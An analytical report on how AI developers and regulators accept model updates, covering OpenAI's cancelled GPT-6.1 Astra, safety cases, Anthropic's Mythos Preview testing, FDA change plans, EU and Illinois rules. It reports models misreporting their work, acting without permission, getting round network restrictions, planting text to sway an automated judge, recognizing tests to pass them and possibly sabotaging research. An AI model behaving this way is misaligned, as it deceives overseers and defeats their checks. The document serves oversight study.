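Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, which thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes at length. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model had become worse in two ways:

- it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done;
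- it more often went ahead without permission, and sometimes used outside services even when that might be unsafe.

This resembles a gate with protected measures, which rejects a candidate that regresses on safety even if it is more capable. It also fits OpenAI's promise, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to block launches over deception and other behavioural problems. In the quoted passages, however, Jain doesn't say how much worse the model was or how large a regression OpenAI would have tolerated, so outsiders can't tell whether the same result would block the next model.

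OpenAI also gave up little by cancelling the model, because GPT-6 Astra, which it kept in use, was less than a month old. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business. He had been more candid about the wider problem in an August interview, quoted by thezvi, where he said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". It would be harder to cancel a model that failed the same checks but was far better than its predecessor and had a strong competitor.

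OpenAI rejected only one trained version of the model and hopes to train its base model further. This is reasonable, since the fault may lie in the later training. But if the tests stay the same, a pass becomes weaker evidence that the problem is fixed as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a training run that doesn't fix the problem still has a 10% chance of passing the alignment tests. If OpenAI tried five such runs independently, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Using new tests for each attempt would reduce this risk, particularly if the training team hadn't seen them.

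### Safety cases before training

The attack on Hugging Face showed that a release decision comes too late to prevent harm during training. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before it trains a frontier model further. OpenAI wants this evidence to develop into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and noted that they could also inform decisions about internal use.

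A safety case breaks a main claim down into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model won't harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it: the model rarely tries to gain unauthorized access, its isolated environment blocks any attempts it makes, and monitors catch any escape in time for someone to intervene. The September incident contradicted the claim about isolation but supported the one about monitoring.

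OpenAI's guidelines follow a similar division, into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Among other things, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they recommend:

- checking training data with both AI agents and people, so that training doesn't reward cheating;
- tracking how often the model recognizes tests, and setting levels that block further progress;
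- keeping the model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders;
- attacking the isolated environment with recent versions of the model to find its weak points;
- storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them;
- running a live monitor that can pause training automatically.

The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run, and the process includes a written case against going ahead.

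These layers, like the stages of a release, add less protection if they tend to fail together. A model that could both escape its environment and edit the monitor's records would defeat two layers at once, which is why it matters that the records can't be altered.

A safety case can state the assumption that safeguards fail independently, so that reviewers can challenge it, but it can't ensure that the list of dangers is complete. thezvi worries about this reliance on listing risks. He calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, and count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts seems particularly useful for an acceptance decision, because otherwise a model that attempts more misconduct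 could look better behaved if it is better contained.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors, though thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what Altman pledged.

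### When the candidate is also the best tester

Anthropic's main behavioural test of Mythos Preview used one model, the investigator, to create difficult situations and another to judge what happened. The company had always used an earlier model as the investigator, to reduce the risk that a model would grade its own behaviour too kindly. But Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at provoking bad behaviour in realistic scenarios, so excluding it would have made the test less demanding, though more independent.

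Anthropic therefore ran the test twice using about 1,150 scenarios, once with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. The details differed, but the comparisons between models showed the same trends. Mythos Preview never scored significantly better than an earlier model with one investigator and significantly worse than that model on the same measure with the other. Anthropic concluded that there was no sign of self-favouring bias.

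This check is useful, but it would detect only a bias large enough to reverse a clear result. It could miss a judge that exaggerates a real improvement or makes a small regression look like no change. Both judges also came from Anthropic, so they may miss the same problems. A separate comparison used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview did about as well as the best models from any developer. A bias specific to Claude is therefore less likely to explain the whole result.

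The choice of scenarios could also favour a new model. Some scenarios continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or early versions of Mythos Preview had behaved badly. Anthropic points out that a new model that was just as bad in different situations would look better on these tests. It doesn't think the effect was large here, and expects that any bias would slightly favour another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The problem would be more serious for a later model trained to fix those sessions, just as a self-modified agent tends to do well on the failures that prompted its modification.

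Models also help select what human reviewers read. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records from the training of Mythos Preview, and tools based on Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated how worrying they were. Researchers then read the summaries and some of the original records. This process showed that the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. No human team could have read all those records, but researchers might never have seen a failure that Opus 4.6 didn't detect.

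A model under review may also try to influence its judge. After an automated judge had repeatedly rejected its code, an early version of Mythos Preview added text intended to make the judge approve the code. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such cases during early internal use and none in the final version. Anthropic thinks the text would fool very few models, but the case is a good reason not to let a single automated judge make the decision.

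Transformer raises a less visible danger, that a capable model could sabotage the code researchers use for experiments, change a few numbers or bury inconvenient results. A successor's test results could then be wrong before any judge saw them. Anthropic treats this as one of its main risk scenarios but considers it very unlikely with present models, mainly because it has found no sign of consistent hidden goals and doubts that earlier models could have concealed them during such heavy use. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the increase in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases.

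### Why these decisions have no error rate

Anthropic expresses its overall verdicts in phrases such as "very low", and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk but doesn't specify how small the risk must be. A statistical acceptance test, by contrast, can be designed to accept at most 5% of worthless candidates.

Risk ratings given in words can hide a gradual increase in risk. Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Each of several releases could be a little riskier than the last and still be rated "very low", much as the medical software got worse through a series of acceptable losses. The labels are also easy to get wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the summary of a later model's system card from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. If the card had given a range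 of probabilities, readers could have judged how much the difference mattered.

Part of the calculation can use numbers. Anthropic separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, if a model attempts sabotage in 1 session in 100,000 and the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, about one attempt succeeds per million sessions. But a model that acts only when it expects to escape detection would succeed more than 10% of the time, so testing the safeguards with planted attempts may underestimate the risk.

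The estimates are also incomplete. Anthropic checks its training environments for faults that could reward cheating, but it hasn't measured how many the process misses, and it knows of some that got through. It also tested how much its training monitor catches, but later clarified that the test covered only one key component of the system.

Even complete measurements of the parts would not give an error rate for the decision. Estimating a false acceptance rate requires applying the same rule to many similar candidates and finding out which ones were bad. Laboratories make few such decisions, and the models, tests and safeguards change each time. Even if a laboratory had released 20 models under identical rules without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of catastrophic releases would be about 14%.

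Many outcomes also stay unknown. Hu and Tang could score the candidates that their gates rejected, but nobody will learn how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with millions of users. A bad acceptance may take years to recognize if the harm is flawed safety research or corrupted training data. The candidate also keeps changing during the tests. Some outside evaluators saw only early versions of Mythos Preview, so part of the evidence for the released model came from earlier ones.

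Human judgement has an advantage over a fixed rule when a new kind of failure appears. OpenAI was able to stop using its long-running model because of incidents that none of its tests had covered, whereas a gate that only compared test scores would have kept the model in use. But judgement leaves little record of how often it is right. A laboratory could create one by writing down, before each internal release, how many incidents of each severity it expects in the first month, then publishing that forecast with the actual counts. After several releases, outsiders would at least know whether assessments such as "very low" had tended to be too optimistic.

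## How do regulators and outside auditors approve systems that keep changing?

Regulators usually approve one version of a product. If a manufacturer retrains approved software that detects irregular heartbeats, the evidence behind the approval describes a version that hospitals no longer use. Requiring a new application for every change delays improvements, but regulators that ignore changes soon don't know what they have approved. The main solution is to approve the procedure for accepting changes along with the first version.

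### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this approach furthest, for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it expects to make later. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts, which the FDA's 2024 edition explains in detail:

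- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes planned, the performance they should achieve, and whether people or software will put them into effect.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do together.

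The modification protocol is an acceptance policy, and the FDA reviews it before any candidate exists. The manufacturer then runs the tests itself and keeps the records. If the manufacturer later applies for a different change, the FDA asks for a summary of the updates made under the plan but doesn't intend to review them again.

The 2024 edition recommends several of the precautions that research loops need. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Manufacturers that reuse test data should also explain how they will avoid learning too much about it, though the guidance sets no limit on the number of uses.

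The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that departing from an authorized plan may make a device "adulterated/misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new application, so a manufacturer can't loosen its acceptance criteria on its own when a promising update fails them.

There is little evidence yet of how well these plans work. Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices didn't use them from 2023 to 2025, according to a study described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. That may change, since an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

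### A change that fits the plan and one that doesn't

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the retrained version detects instability nearly as well as the original. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a drop of up to 3 percentage points.

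The retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms. On 1,000 new test episodes, it detects 20 that the original missed and misses 30 that the original detected, a loss of 1 percentage point. The 95% lower confidence bound on the change is about −2.2 points, which is within the margin. The manufacturer can release the update, revise the label and inform users without a new application. If the manufacturer had tested only 100 episodes and measured the same loss, the bound would have been about −4.7 points and the update would have failed.

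In the FDA's second scenario, retraining leaves both the false alarm rate and the detection rate unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. That ability could be more valuable than fewer false alarms. The manufacturer still needs a new application before claiming that the device predicts instability, because the plan includes no method for testing such predictions.

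The 2024 edition also recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version, which limits bio-creep but doesn't fully prevent it. Suppose good updates raise the detection rate from 90% to 96%, and each later update loses 1 point. If measurement were perfect, every update would pass both comparisons until the rate fell to 87%. Comparing each update with every approved version, as Feng and colleagues recommend, would stop the decline at 93%.

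### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" (reproduced on the website Springlex, 2024). Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

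If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could plan to retrain its screening software every month on new applications, within stated limits on accuracy and bias. If the software started deciding which employees to dismiss, it would need a new assessment because its purpose would have changed.

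The EU procedure often involves less outside scrutiny than the FDA's. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The same company can therefore write the plan, decide whether a change falls outside it and assess the result. The line between a planned change and a substantial modification is also still vague. The EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on this in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European think tank CERRE.

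None of this applies yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under these rules, a company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new model and have to document it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. Rewriting prompts, tools and memory uses no training computation, so an agent could change its behaviour completely this way without reaching the threshold.

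### Outside checks on frontier developers

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that train the most capable models. According to WSGR Data Advisor, most of the law's requirements apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that such a developer needs an annual audit starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

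The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. The law requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, so the audit covers the acceptance procedure but not each update. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. The developer writes this report itself and doesn't need anyone's approval to deploy. California and New York have similar transparency laws, but neither requires recurring audits, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*.

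Unlike the FDA's system, the Illinois law also gives developers control of the rules. A developer can change its safety framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a framework that the developer had weakened a few months earlier, although the public would be able to see the change.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 along with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The outside party assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended, so it too reviews the procedure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't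 appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence or set rules for handling conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the largest risks, and still claim an independent assessment. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from formal standards for them, but she is right that the accord lacks these rules.

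Evaluators embedded in a laboratory could examine updates more closely, because they can look at a model before employees use it and request tests while there is still time to act on the results. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. How much these evaluators achieve depends on what they are allowed to see, and OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors have already drawn criticism on that point. Access alone doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a release.

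A US executive order from June 2026 comes closest to outside review of individual models. It provides for a 30-day government review before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

| Check | What outsiders review | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Acceptance procedure and compliance, once a year | Begin in 2028 |
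| White House accord | Whether the developer's controls work | Signed, voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Individual models and the procedure, if access allows | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| US executive order | Individual models before release | Signed in June 2026 |

### Could a change plan cover a self-modifying agent?

A plan fixed in advance suits changes with known limits. Such a plan could allow the refund agent to reword its instructions for handling timeouts, as long as each new version passes a set of regression tests and never sends a second refund. The regulator could approve those tests once, and the agent could then make hundreds of edits without separate approval for each one.

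The plan fails when the agent makes a kind of change that the plan doesn't cover. Suppose the agent writes itself a tool that issues store credit whenever the payment company is slow to respond. Customers are happier, the regression tests show no double refunds, and the gate accepts the update. But no test checks whether a customer can collect both the credit and the refund. The manufacturer of the patient monitor noticed that its model had a new ability, but an agent can acquire one without anyone noticing, because the gate measures only what the plan lists.

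The impact assessment has the same problem. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes so that it can review them efficiently. It expects the manufacturer to discuss how each change affects the others. Five planned changes can combine in 26 ways, which a careful team could consider, but twenty can combine in more than a million. A self-modifying agent may accept hundreds of changes that nobody listed beforehand.

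It would be more practical to decide in advance what the agent may not change. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those changes. For an agent, the boundaries could cover its permissions, its safety rules, the tests, the logs and the gate, and software outside the agent's control would enforce them. Any edit that crossed a boundary would need a new review. This rule would have caught the store-credit tool if issuing credit required a new permission, but not if the agent already had that permission. It also wouldn't detect permitted edits that together weaken a safeguard, as in the experiments by So and colleagues.

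The FDA is considering whether its current approach suits generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's August 2026 discussion paper notes that medical devices using generative AI can change through the underlying model, prompts, guardrails or the logic that coordinates them. These are largely the parts of a harness. One idea is to assess a device's competence somewhat as hospitals assess physicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Another is to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

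Monitoring can take a long time to detect rare harm, as it does in a staged release. The FDA issued its paper only for discussion, not to set policy, and the comment period ended on 19 October, according to The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Auditors who rely on the developer's tests

An audit of the procedure can establish that a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but it may not reveal that the tests are flawed. Suppose a laboratory's framework blocks any model that attempts sabotage in more than 1% of test sessions. A model that recognizes the tests attempts no sabotage during them, so the laboratory releases it. An auditor who checks the records will find that the laboratory followed its framework.

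Auditors can avoid this by collecting some evidence of their own. They could test a sample of accepted updates on tasks the developer has never seen, or submit deliberately faulty candidates to find out how many the gate accepts. If an auditor retested 30 randomly chosen updates from the past year and found that all were real improvements, the 95% upper bound on the share of the gate's acceptances that were wrong would be about 10%. This assumes that the retests are accurate, which requires many tasks for each update. Retesting a sample of this size is feasible for an agent that accepts hundreds of small changes, but not for a laboratory that releases a few models a year.

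Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly tests. An agent that accepts one update a day would change about 90 times between tests, so the certificate would usually apply to an old version. Retesting after a set number of updates, or after any change of model, would suit such an agent better than testing on a fixed schedule.

### Is it practical to review every update?

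Alternatively, an outsider could approve each update before it takes effect. The main objection is that this would be far too slow. If every update needed a 30-day review before work on the next could begin, an agent that now changes daily could change only 12 times a year. Delay can also cause harm. If a fault makes the refund agent send 20 double refunds a day, a 30-day review of the repair would allow another 600.

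More reviewers would shorten the wait but might not improve the decisions. A person who has to approve dozens of small edits a day will probably start to trust the agent's summaries. The laboratories' experience with code review suggests that reviewers already face growing pressure to do this. An outsider who looks at one edit at a time may also miss slow declines and harmful combinations of edits, which only a test of the whole agent can reveal.

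The objection is convincing for small, reversible changes, but it doesn't justify leaving every decision to the developer. Most updates can go through a gate that an outsider has approved and regularly tests. The outsider's time is better spent on the few updates that give the agent new permissions, allow irreversible actions, or change the gate. Software should identify these updates from the permissions and files they change, because an agent that classified its own updates could label a risky one as routine.
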